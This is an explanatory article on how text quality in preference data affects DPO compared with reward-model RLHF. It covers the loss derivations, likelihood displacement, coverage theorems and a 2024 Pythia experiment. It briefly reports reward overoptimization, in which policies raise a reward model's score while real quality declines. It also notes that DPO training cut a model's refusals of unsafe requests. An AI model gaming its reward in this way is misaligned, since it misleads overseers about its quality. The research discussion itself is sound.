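# How text quality in preference data affects DPO compared with reward-model-based RLHF

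## Preference data and the two ways of training on it

Preference data is training material for language models in which each example consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as better than the other. Developers use it near the end of training, after the model has learned to predict text from a huge collection of documents and to follow instructions. The model then learns from preference data which of its possible answers people would rather read.

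Two methods dominate this stage. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first turns the preference pairs into a scoring model, called a reward model, and then trains the language model to write responses that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the scoring model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Both can start from the same dataset, but poor response texts in it need not harm both equally, and Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, reported that DPO is the more sensitive of the two. (Some researchers use "RLHF" as an umbrella term that includes DPO. Below it always means the version with a reward model.)

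### What a preference pair contains

Suppose the prompt is "How long do I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" One response reads "Six minutes in boiling water, then cool it under the tap." The other reads "Boil it for a few minutes." A labeller marks the six-minute answer as better, which makes it the chosen response and the vague one the rejected response. Many datasets record this label without a score for either response or a reason for the choice.

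*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, describes a procedure in which the model itself writes both responses and people pick the better one. Developers often reuse public datasets instead, which come from more varied sources. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares 14 of them. Some rely on human annotators, some on votes on Reddit comments and similar posts, and some on the outputs and judgments of other language models. The responses and the rankings can also come from different sources, as when a person ranks two machine-written texts.

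Most preference data now includes machine-written text. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a collection of public preference pairs from over 40 sources, in which more than 99% of the pairs contain prompts or responses written by a language model. One reason is that synthetic data is cheaper. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a human-labelled pair at about $1.30 and that of a synthetic pair at one or two cents.

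Methods for making synthetic pairs vary considerably. For Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, large models wrote several responses to each prompt and GPT-4o scored them. According to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), the highest-scoring response became the chosen one and a lower-scoring response the rejected one. The institute's later *Olmo 3* (2025) uses many unscored pairs, in which a model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen response and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 125,000 such pairs in one Olmo 3 model's DPO data, along with others for which GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected responses from the outputs of 23 open models.

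### RLHF step by step

A language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x by multiplying the probabilities of the response's successive tokens (words or pieces of words). In reinforcement learning, the thing that acts is called a policy, and here the policy is the language model.

RLHF usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Trainers take prompts x with good responses y and adjust the model π to make those responses more probable, by minimising the average of −log π(y|x). The model learns by imitating these responses and gets no examples of what to avoid. A frozen copy of the resulting model then serves as the reference model, π₀, and later training discourages the policy from straying from it.

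Next comes the reward model. The usual assumption is that each response has some hidden reward r(x, y), and that labellers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(y₁ is preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A one-point lead gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding ten points to both leaves these probabilities the same.

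The reward model is typically the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. With y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, its training minimises

Reward model loss = −E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ]

where E is the average over the dataset. On the egg pair, the loss falls as the score of the six-minute answer rises above the score of the vague one.

In the last step the policy trains against this scorer. The aim is to maximise

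E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the prompts come from a prompt collection and the responses y come from the policy itself. The second term is a penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ], summed over all responses y

The divergence is zero when the policy and the reference model agree exactly, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are improbable under the reference model. β (beta) sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

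According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. On the first point, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that training against a fixed reward model almost always keeps raising that model's score, while quality by human standards improves for a time and then often declines.

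Ordinary gradient descent can't train the policy to maximize the reward directly, because choosing a token is a discrete step that gradients can't pass through. Trainers therefore use reinforcement learning, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and PPO raises or lowers the probability of such responses in small steps. This loop needs prompts but doesn't use the responses in the preference dataset.

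### How DPO removes the reward model

DPO starts from the same objective. For any given reward, the policy that maximises it has a known form:

πᵣ(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by a factor that grows with the response's reward. Dividing by Z(x), the total of these products over all possible responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) can't be computed in practice because there are far too many possible responses.

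Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[ πᵣ(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair. Since Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, the term cancels. What remains goes into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training, π, in place of πᵣ:

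DPO loss = −E[ log σ( β log[ π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ] ) ]

The quantity β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] is the implicit reward. It is positive when the response has become more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative when it has become less probable. The language model therefore also serves as the reward model, so one round of ordinary training replaces two stages.

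At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the predicted chance that the chosen response wins is 50%. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) notes that practitioners often set β between 0.03 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, raising the predicted chance to 88% requires the probability of the chosen response, relative to the rejected one, to grow by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. For a chosen response of 100 tokens, this means making each token only about 22% more probable, if the rejected response's probability stays the same.

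In theory, the two methods aim at the same ideal policy, but they use the texts differently. DPO trains the policy directly on the dataset's responses. For example, the loss raises the probability of "Six minutes in boiling water, then cool it under the tap" relative to "Boil it for a few minutes". In RLHF, the same two sentences train only the reward model, and the policy learns from its own outputs. It might write "Six and a half minutes for a large egg straight from the fridge", which appears nowhere in the data, and receive a high score for it. DPO skips this step for convenience. As Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, DPO needs less memory and generates no text during training, but it fits only the preference data it is given.

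An RLHF policy can also learn directly from the text in preference data. Banerjee and colleagues build their SFT data from the chosen responses in the preference pairs, and Morimura and colleagues do the same with one of their datasets. If an RLHF pipeline starts this way, its policy learns to imitate any poor chosen responses before a reward model exists.

### Four properties that go by the name of data quality

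Researchers who call preference data good or bad may mean any of four things. Text quality is how good a response is, regardless of what it is paired with. The quality gap is how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one. Label accuracy is how often the response marked as better really is better. The fourth is whether the responses are on-policy, meaning that they were sampled from the model being trained. The egg pair shows how each of these can change. An imaginary cook gave the marks out of ten, and the model being trained wrote both responses in the original pair.

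| Version | Chosen response | Rejected response | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | Six minutes in boiling water, then cool it under the tap. | Boil it for a few minutes. | 7 and 4 |
| Lower text quality | Boil it for a few minutes. | Boil it. | 4 and 1 |
| Wider quality gap | Six minutes in boiling water, then cool it under the tap. | Boil it. | 7 and 1 |
| Wrong label | Boil it for a few minutes. | Six minutes in boiling water, then cool it under the tap. | 4 and 7 |
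| Not on-policy | Lower it into boiling water for six minutes; a cold rinse stops the cooking. (from a cookbook) | Give it a few minutes at the boil. (from a cookbook) | 7 and 4 |

The response "Boil it for a few minutes" is rejected in the original pair and chosen in the pair with lower text quality. Both labels are correct, and the chosen response scores three marks higher in each pair. The two pairs may be about equally useful for training a reward model, which only has to learn which text is better. But the lower-quality pair pushes a policy trained directly on the texts towards a vague answer.

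The properties are not fully independent. The gap is the difference between the two responses' scores, so changing it requires changing at least one response. An experimenter has to decide which response to keep fixed, and in the table it is the chosen one. Labelling errors also lower the average quality of the chosen responses, because each error marks the worse response as chosen.

Such errors seem to be common. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, ran an independent reward model over five public DPO datasets. In four of them, the model scored the chosen response above the rejected one in only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the disagreement must be the reward model's own error, and some reflects questions on which reasonable people differ. Banerjee and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 63% for a well-known human-labelled dataset.

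An experiment in *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) comes close to isolating the effect of the labels. Each prompt had one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. In one version of the dataset, a reward model picked the winner of each pair. In the other, the stronger model's response always won. The texts were identical, but the labels differed on roughly 30% of pairs. DPO on the reward model's labels raised a small Llama model's win rate on a standard chat test from about 14% to 20%, while always preferring the stronger model's response lowered it to about 10%. For a second Llama model, the gap between the two versions was less than one point, so the size of the effect varies a lot.

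A preference pair is on-policy only for the model that generated it. It gradually becomes off-policy even for that model, because training changes the model but not the dataset.

### How experiments measure quality

Asking people to grade every response is slow and expensive, so most experiments use a substitute, such as a gold reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It treated this model's scores as the truth, used them to label 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. Because the labels are correct by definition, an experimenter can vary text quality without labelling errors affecting the results.

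A reward model's loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so the zero point is arbitrary and a negative score does not mean a bad response. Researchers often shift the scale so that the starting model's average score is zero. Comparisons of text quality between two datasets are most reliable when both use the same prompts.

Another stand-in is a judge model, a general language model that reads two responses and picks the better one. The usual result is a win rate. AlpacaEval 2, a widely used benchmark, reports how often the judge prefers the trained model's answer to one from GPT-4 Turbo. A length-controlled version corrects for judges' tendency to favour longer answers. Banerjee and colleagues checked their judge against two people on 50 comparisons for each of two tasks. It agreed with them 66–78% of the time, while the two people agreed with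 each other on 80% of the comparisons in one task and 60% in the other. The judge was therefore roughly as reliable as a second person, which makes it useful for averages over many comparisons but poor for single cases.

Using one scorer both to build the preference data and to grade the trained models can inflate the results. In their comparison of DPO with RLHF, Morimura and colleagues used the same gold reward model to select the responses and to score the trained models. If such a scorer overrates long answers, the "high-quality" dataset will contain longer answers, a model trained on it will write longer answers, and its score will rise whether or not the answers have improved. RLHF has the same problem, because its reward model learns from the same scorer's labels. In a separate test of their filtering method on other data, they added GPT-4o win rates and a small human evaluation.

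Pan and colleagues sorted responses with one reward model and used separate measures to judge the trained models: AlpacaEval 2 and tests such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. This separation makes the design stronger, though two different language models can still share a bias toward long answers. Tests with known answers avoid that problem, but they measure mathematics or factual recall, and a model can do well on them and still give poor practical advice.

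## Why poor responses might hurt DPO more

Poor responses could plausibly hurt DPO more than RLHF, because DPO trains the policy on the dataset's own texts, while RLHF uses them only to train a reward model. This is uncertain, though, because DPO often makes even the chosen responses less probable, and RLHF depends on a reward model that may inaccurately score text unlike its training data.

### What one DPO update does

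Let Δ stand for the chosen response's lead in implicit reward, which is the expression inside σ in the DPO loss. The loss on a single pair is then −log σ(Δ), and its derivative with respect to Δ is −(1 − σ(Δ)), which equals −σ(−Δ). Within Δ, only the policy's two log-probabilities, each multiplied by β, change during training. The chain rule then gives the gradient:

∇loss = −β · σ(−Δ) · [ ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ]

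Gradient descent moves against this gradient, so each step pushes towards a higher log-probability for the chosen response and a lower one for the rejected response, scaled by the weight σ(−Δ). This weight is the probability, according to the implicit rewards, that the rejected response is preferred. It starts at 0.5 for every pair and falls to 0.12 when the chosen response's implicit reward is two points higher, so pairs that the policy already ranks clearly in the labelled order contribute little. If the rejected response's implicit reward is two points higher, the weight is 0.88.

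This formula doesn't measure how good either response is. The original egg pair (marks of 7 and 4) and its lower-quality version (4 and 1) both start with a weight of 0.5, so DPO initially pushes as hard towards "Boil it for a few minutes" in the weaker pair as towards the six-minute answer in the better one.

The corresponding gradient for the RLHF objective is

E[ ( r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] ) · ∇log π(y|x) ], averaged over responses y from the policy itself

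The average of ∇log π over the policy's own outputs is zero, so subtracting the same number from every score leaves the gradient unchanged. RLHF therefore pushes a response up or down depending on whether its score, after the penalty, is above or below the policy's average. If the policy's usual answer to the egg question deserves a 6, RLHF with an accurate reward model pushes the vague answer down, even though it won its comparison in the data.

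### The argument that poor chosen responses crowd out better ones

Morimura and colleagues are more concerned about poor chosen responses than good rejected ones. If the rejected response in a pair is good, DPO makes it less probable, but they think this does little damage because a language model has many other ways to phrase a good answer. Training on a poor chosen response makes that response more probable, and since all probabilities must sum to one, they argue that better responses lose some probability.

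Their Proposition B.1 adds that DPO is more sensitive to the chosen response than to the rejected one. Write g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and α for the learning rate. One update changes the parameters by αβσ(−Δ)(g⁺ − g⁻). For a small step, the change in a response's log-probability is the dot product of this update with the response's own gradient:

change in log π(y⁺|x) ≈ αβσ(−Δ) · ( ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻ )

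change in log π(y⁻|x) ≈ −αβσ(−Δ) · ( ‖g⁻‖² − g⁺·g⁻ )

The proposition assumes that the two gradients have about the same length and are nearly orthogonal, so g⁺·g⁻ is close to zero. The chosen response's log-probability then rises by as much as the rejected one's falls. Equal changes in log-probability are equal percentage changes in probability, so if the chosen response is δ times as probable as the rejected one, its probability changes δ times as much. With probabilities of 2% and 1%, for example, a 5% change moves the chosen response by 0.1 percentage points and the rejected one by 0.05. Morimura and colleagues expect δ to exceed 1 as training goes on, and conclude that the quality of the chosen response matters more.

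To check the assumptions, Morimura and colleagues sampled 16 continuations of the prompt "Let's talk about" from the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 large and compared the gradients for all 120 pairs. The gradients had similar lengths and were nearly orthogonal. But that prompt is so open that its continuations can be about anything, while two answers to a question about eggs share a subject, a vocabulary and often whole phrases, so the result may not hold for them. Morimura and colleagues call the assumptions strong and ask for more tests.

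Even if the assumptions hold, δ depends more on response length than on training. Each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one, so a long chosen response is usually far less probable than a short rejected one, both before and after DPO. The sum-to-one argument also has a gap. Any probability the chosen response gains must come from other responses, but it could come from the rejected response rather than a better one.

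### Why the chosen response can become less probable

The formulas above also show that the update lowers the chosen response's log-probability, log π(y⁺|x), when g⁺·g⁻ is larger than ‖g⁺‖². This can happen when the two responses are so similar that making the rejected one less likely also makes the chosen one less likely. The loss still improves because it depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, and the rejected response's falls further.

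Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. Earlier explanations had blamed limited model capacity, multi-token responses or competition between training examples, so the researchers removed as many of these complications as they could by training models with DPO on a single prompt whose chosen and rejected answers were one token each. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. This was harmless because variants such as "yes" gained the most probability. But when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most.

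A simplified example shows how the opposite answer can become more likely. Suppose the model placed words on a single scale from negative to positive, with "Never" at −1.5, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Training it to prefer "No" over "Never" moves it in the positive direction, which lowers the score of "Never" most, lowers "No" somewhat, and raises "Yes". Real models use thousands of dimensions, but Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the same cause. They find that what the two responses have in common cancels out, and the remaining difference may point towards a different response.

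For longer responses, they derive a similarity measure called the CHES score. They sum the network's internal vectors over the tokens of each response, take the dot product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum. This has the same form as g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁺‖², with internal vectors in place of gradients. Training on a pair with a high score is likely to make its chosen response less probable. In their most practical test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented the drop and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

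The average log-probability of chosen responses can still fall when the pairs are dissimilar. If the reference model has already learned to imitate the chosen responses, they resemble its own samples. The average of log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] over samples from π₀ equals −KL(π₀ ‖ π), which is never positive, so any movement away from the reference model lowers the average log-probability of those samples. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes earlier work that concluded from this that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of chosen responses. That seems too strong when the chosen responses come from another source, because the reference model may give them little probability to begin with.

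Several 2026 papers report the effect in ordinary DPO training. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) finds that on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human-labelled dialogues, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses can fall in a 410-million-parameter model even as the gap between them widens. The lost probability moves to outputs in which the model was already confident. The fall also tends to persist: in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links the effect to reports that DPO harms mathematics and reasoning, where few responses are correct and shifting probability away from them is harmful.

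These findings undercut the literal version of the crowding-out argument, because a poor chosen response can't take probability from better ones if its own probability is falling. They also suggest that the problem may sometimes be the similarity of the two responses rather than their quality, since two excellent but nearly identical answers are more prone to displacement than a mediocre answer paired with a terrible one. And if DPO learns mainly from the difference between two responses, a pair of weak ones may still provide a useful training signal.

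Displacement points to another possible disadvantage of DPO. The DPO loss depends only on responses in the dataset, so it doesn't show when probability shifts to bad text outside the dataset. An RLHF policy that shifts this way soon generates the bad text during training, and the reward model can then score it low.

### Good responses that the data lacks

Pan and colleagues analyze the problem in terms of coverage, which is whether the dataset contains responses as good as those the model should learn to write. They show in Theorem 4.1 that if a high-reward response never appears in the comparison data, a DPO step leaves its probability unchanged. DPO therefore cannot directly make that response more likely, however low the loss gets.

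The theorem is too strong if taken literally. Its proof assumes that the log-ratio of each response can change without affecting the others. But probabilities must sum to one, so the probability of an unseen response can rise or fall when those of the seen responses change. A language model also uses the same parameters for every response. Training on "Six minutes in boiling water" will probably make "Six and a half minutes in boiling water" more likely, even if the second sentence isn't in the data. The theorem supports only the narrower claim that an unseen response gets no training signal of its own.

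For responses that do appear, by their Proposition 4.2, the probability rises if the policy underestimates how often the response wins, and falls if the policy overestimates it. This win rate is an average over the responses it is compared with in the data. "Boil it for a few minutes" wins most of its comparisons against "Boil it." and would lose most of its comparisons against the six-minute answer. Whether DPO makes the vague answer more likely therefore depends on which responses it is compared with in the dataset.

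Theorem 4.3 describes where DPO ends up if it minimises its loss completely. Let p⁺(y|x) be the distribution of chosen responses and p⁻(y|x) that of rejected ones, and assume that the two sides of each pair are independent draws. For any two responses y and y′, the data has y beating y′ at a rate of p⁺(y|x) · p⁻(y′|x) and y′ beating y at a rate of p⁺(y′|x) · p⁻(y|x). The loss is lowest when the odds predicted by the policy match these rates. This requires each implicit reward to equal log[ p⁺(y|x) / p⁻(y|x) ], up to a constant, and so

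π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · [ p⁺(y|x) / p⁻(y|x) ]^(1/β)

The implicit reward at this optimum measures how much more typical a response is of the chosen responses than of the rejected ones. A dull answer can therefore score highly if the chosen responses are mostly dull and the rejected ones are mostly worse.

Pan and colleagues infer that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. They point to the special case where β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model. Then p⁻ and π₀ cancel and the optimal policy is exactly p⁺, so the trained model would write exactly as well as the chosen responses.

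At β = 0.1, the value they use in their experiments, the exponent is 10 and the terms no longer cancel. Suppose the reference model generates the rejected responses and gives a good answer half the time and a poor one otherwise, while 60% of the chosen responses are good. At β = 1, the optimal policy also gives the good answer 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, the good answer's ratio of 0.6/0.5 becomes 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, while the poor answer's ratio of 0.4/0.5 becomes 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. The optimal policy then gives the good answer about 98% of the time, compared with 60% in the chosen responses.

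At small β, the theorem implies a quality limit closer to the best response in the data than to the average chosen response, provided that the best response appears more often as chosen than as rejected. The large exponent also amplifies irrelevant differences. A stylistic trait that is only 10% more common among chosen responses than rejected ones ends up about 2.6 times as common as in the reference model. In practice, training usually stops long before the optimum, and a dataset with one pair per prompt gives only a rough estimate of the ratio of chosen to rejected frequencies. A cap near the quality of the chosen responses may therefore still hold as a rule of thumb, but testing this would require experiments that vary that quality.

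### A three-response example

To compare the two methods, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 3, 1 and 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so its average reward is 0.90. The policy has one adjustable logit per response, a number whose exponential is proportional to the response's probability. Labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, so B beats C in 73% of comparisons and A beats C in 95%. β is 1.

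Suppose the model is trained with DPO only on comparisons of B with C, so the best response, A, never appears. Training settles when B's implicit reward leads C's by one point. The two logits receive equal and opposite gradients, so B's rises by 0.5 and C's falls by 0.5, while A's does not change. The relative weights are then 0.2 for A, 0.3 · e^0.5 ≈ 0.495 for B and 0.5 · e^−0.5 ≈ 0.303 for C. Rescaled to sum to one, these weights give an average reward of 1.10.

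For RLHF, the optimal policy weights each response by its starting probability times exp(r/β). If the reward model scores all three responses correctly, the weights are 0.2 · e³ ≈ 4.02, 0.3 · e ≈ 0.82 and 0.5, and the average reward is 2.41. But if the reward model was trained on comparisons of B with C, its training data didn't include A. If it scores A at −1, A's weight drops to 0.2 · e⁻¹ ≈ 0.07 and the average reward drops to 0.75, which is lower than before training.

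| Training | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average true reward | Same at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| DPO, B against C | 0.200 | 0.496 | 0.304 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| DPO, A against C | 0.685 | 0.229 | 0.085 | 2.29 | 3.00 |
| RLHF, all scores correct | 0.753 | 0.153 | 0.094 | 2.41 | 3.00 |
| RLHF, A scored at −1 | 0.053 | 0.587 | 0.360 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

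Replacing B with A as the preferred response in the comparisons raises DPO's result from 1.10 to 2.29, while RLHF with an accurate scorer reaches 2.41 with either response. This pattern is consistent with DPO being more sensitive to response quality, but it comes entirely from the assumption that the scorer rates A accurately.

DPO on B against C produces the same policy RLHF would if its reward model scored A at 0.5, halfway between B and C. In this setting, RLHF therefore beats DPO whenever its reward model scores A, the unseen response, above 0.5, even if that score is inaccurate, and does worse than DPO whenever the score is below 0.5.

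The example also shows that B can crowd out the better response, A, but only when training goes far enough. At β = 1, B gains almost all its extra probability from C, and A hardly changes. At β = 0.1, B's implicit reward must still exceed C's by one point, but this now requires the difference between their log-probabilities to change by 10. C's probability falls close to zero, B ends up with almost all the probability, and A falls from 0.2 to about 0.004.

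Labels that always favour B have a similar effect even at β = 1, because the loss then keeps falling as the gap grows. The average reward rises to about 1.19, then falls towards 1 as B takes probability from A as well as C.

### When the two methods are equivalent

In the example, DPO and RLHF differ because the comparisons leave out one response. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) instead assume perfect optimisation and unlimited comparisons between responses sampled from the reference model. They judge each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty. Under these assumptions, how DPO and RLHF compare depends on what the policy and the reward model can represent.

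| Can the policy represent the ideal policy? | Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Which method does better? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Neither; both reach the ideal policy |
| No | Yes | RLHF does at least as well as DPO |
| Yes | No | DPO does at least as well as RLHF |
| No | No | Neither, if the reward model and DPO's implicit reward can represent the same functions; otherwise it varies |

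When the policy model is too limited, RLHF can still learn the true reward and then look for the best policy the model can represent. DPO instead fits the preferences as closely as it can, which isn't the same as looking for the best policy. When the reward model is too limited, RLHF optimises a distorted reward, while DPO avoids this problem because it doesn't use a separate reward model. Shi and colleagues saw both patterns in small tests with GPT-2 large, in which they froze half of the policy's layers or most of the reward model's. Those tests used an online form of DPO that collects new comparisons during training, so they are weaker evidence about DPO on a fixed dataset.

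Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, set a further condition. They argue that the methods share an objective only if the ideal RLHF policy gives every chosen response a higher probability than its rejected partner. With r* for the true reward, this requires

log[ π₀(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ] > −[ r*(x, y⁺) − r*(x, y⁻) ] / β

For a one-point difference in reward at β = 0.1, the condition fails once the reference model assigns the rejected response about 22,000 times the probability of the chosen one. Twenty extra tokens in the chosen response, each with a probability of 0.6, are enough to produce that ratio.

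The failure is real, but it doesn't distinguish DPO from RLHF in the way Yang and colleagues claim. Their equations show that when the condition fails, the ideal RLHF policy also prefers the rejected response, because the penalty for moving away from the reference model outweighs the gain in reward. DPO's derivation uses only differences in reward, and the formula for those differences holds whichever response is more probable. DPO therefore arrives at the same policy as RLHF when data is unlimited and the policy is flexible, as Shi and colleagues' result implies. The condition is more useful as a warning that, with either method, a lower loss or a higher reward doesn't guarantee that the policy will prefer the better response.

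Yang and colleagues do identify a practical problem for DPO. Its weight σ(−Δ) measures progress relative to the reference model. If the reference model gives the rejected response a much higher probability than the chosen one, the weight can become small while the chosen response is still less probable, and training slows before it reverses their order.

### What a reward model can learn from poor responses

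Theory gives RLHF some support when datasets are finite, as real ones are. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which a response has two tokens and the true reward for the first depends on only k out of d features. A reward model that uses this sparsity can reduce its squared error to the order of k · log(d)/n, where n is the number of comparisons. DPO's error is at least of the order of d/n once n is large enough. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, k · log(d) is about 69 and d is 1,000, but the unknown constants make the ratio only a rough guide.

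DPO's task is harder because a policy generates a response one token at a time, while a reward model scores a finished response. The policy's probabilities for each token must already reflect how good the likely continuations are. Those continuations depend on the reference model, so a simple reward can turn into a complicated target for the policy. In Shi and colleagues' tests on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, the separate reward model's advantage over DPO's implicit reward grew as the data shrank.

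This advantage is in how efficiently a method learns from the comparisons it has. The k · log(d)/n result measures error on the dataset's own pairs, while the three-response example depends on a response outside them. Yang and colleagues cite more direct evidence: Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that DPO's implicit reward generalises much worse than a separate reward model when the test data differs from the training data.

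A theorem about coverage also seems to favor RLHF. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, present a result by Song and colleagues that methods such as DPO need data covering the responses of every possible policy, while online reinforcement learning needs data covering only those of the best policy. The difference matters when the data includes excellent responses but leaves out many bad ones, because DPO's loss can't detect the model drifting towards the bad responses that were left out.

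Poor text leaves the opposite gap in the data, which now lacks excellent responses. In the three-response example, the best policy mainly produces A, and comparisons of B with C don't cover A. The data therefore fails the weaker requirement too, and the theorem gives no guarantee for RLHF. Raheja and Pochhi attribute the result to online methods' ability to explore good responses that the data lacks. But finding such a response helps the policy only if the reward model scores it highly, and they list generalisation to unfamiliar responses among the approximations that RLHF has to make.

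Whether the reward model will recognise better responses depends on what it learns from the comparisons. In the three-response example, comparing B with C reveals nothing about A because the responses share no features. Real texts do share features, so a reward model that has seen "Boil it for a few minutes" beat "Boil it." may learn that more detail is better and give a high score to "Six minutes in boiling water, then cool it under the tap". It would then also give a high score to "Sixteen minutes in boiling water, then cool it under the tap", which ruins the soft yolk. It can learn the difference only from pairs with better responses or from knowledge it picked up before preference training.

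## The 2024 experiment that found DPO more sensitive

The most direct evidence that poor text hurts DPO more than RLHF comes from a small experiment that Morimura and colleagues at the Japanese company CyberAgent presented at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, in November 2024. They trained the same language model with DPO and with PPO, once on a dataset of relatively good responses and once on a dataset in which half the pairs were weaker. DPO did worse with the weaker dataset, while PPO did about equally well with both.

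### How the team built the datasets

The policy was a 160-million-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models made for research. The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a testbed for methods that learn from human feedback. Morimura and colleagues fine-tuned the model on AlpacaFarm's demonstration answers. Both methods started from the resulting SFT model, which also generated every response in the preference data. The gold reward model, which scored the responses, was a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project.

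For the "low" dataset, the SFT model wrote two responses to each prompt, and the one with the higher gold score became the chosen response. For the "high" dataset, it wrote 16 responses to each prompt. The one with the highest gold score became the chosen response, and one picked at random from the other 15 became the rejected response. The "mix" dataset took half its pairs from "low" and half from "high", and no prompt appeared in both halves. The average gold scores were as follows:

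| Dataset | Chosen responses | Rejected responses | Quality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | −0.95 | −2.79 | 1.84 |
| Mix | −1.55 | −2.98 | 1.43 |
| Low | −2.15 | −3.18 | 1.03 |

The responses in the low dataset are ordinary samples from the SFT model, so their average score of −2.67 estimates the model's normal quality. The chosen responses score half a point higher. On average, the better of two samples outranks about 67% of what the model would write for the prompt, and the best of 16 outranks about 94%. If the gold scores behave like Bradley–Terry rewards, a typical chosen response from the high dataset would beat a typical one from the low dataset about 77% of the time.

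All of this text is weak, however, compared with a larger model's output. The team built the same kinds of dataset with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the chosen responses in its low dataset average −0.24, well above the −0.95 of the smaller model's high dataset. "High" and "low" therefore rank datasets only within one model, and the experiment compares weak text with somewhat weaker text.

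The design does rule out some other explanations for a difference between datasets. Every label agrees with the gold score, so labelling errors can't be the cause. All the responses are on-policy at the start of training, so the cause can't be a difference in which model wrote them. The SFT stage used separate demonstrations, so the preference texts could affect PPO's policy only through the reward model.

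### What happened to DPO and PPO

The comparison used the high and mix datasets. For PPO, the researchers trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on the preference pairs, then used its scores to train the policy. For DPO, they made eight passes through the pairs. Both methods used a β of 0.1. The gold reward model scored the trained policies.

Over five runs, DPO's average reward was lower after training on mix than after training on high, while PPO's was about the same on both. The two methods reached comparable rewards overall, so PPO's stability wasn't simply due to a failure to learn. Morimura and colleagues show these results in a chart without listing the values.

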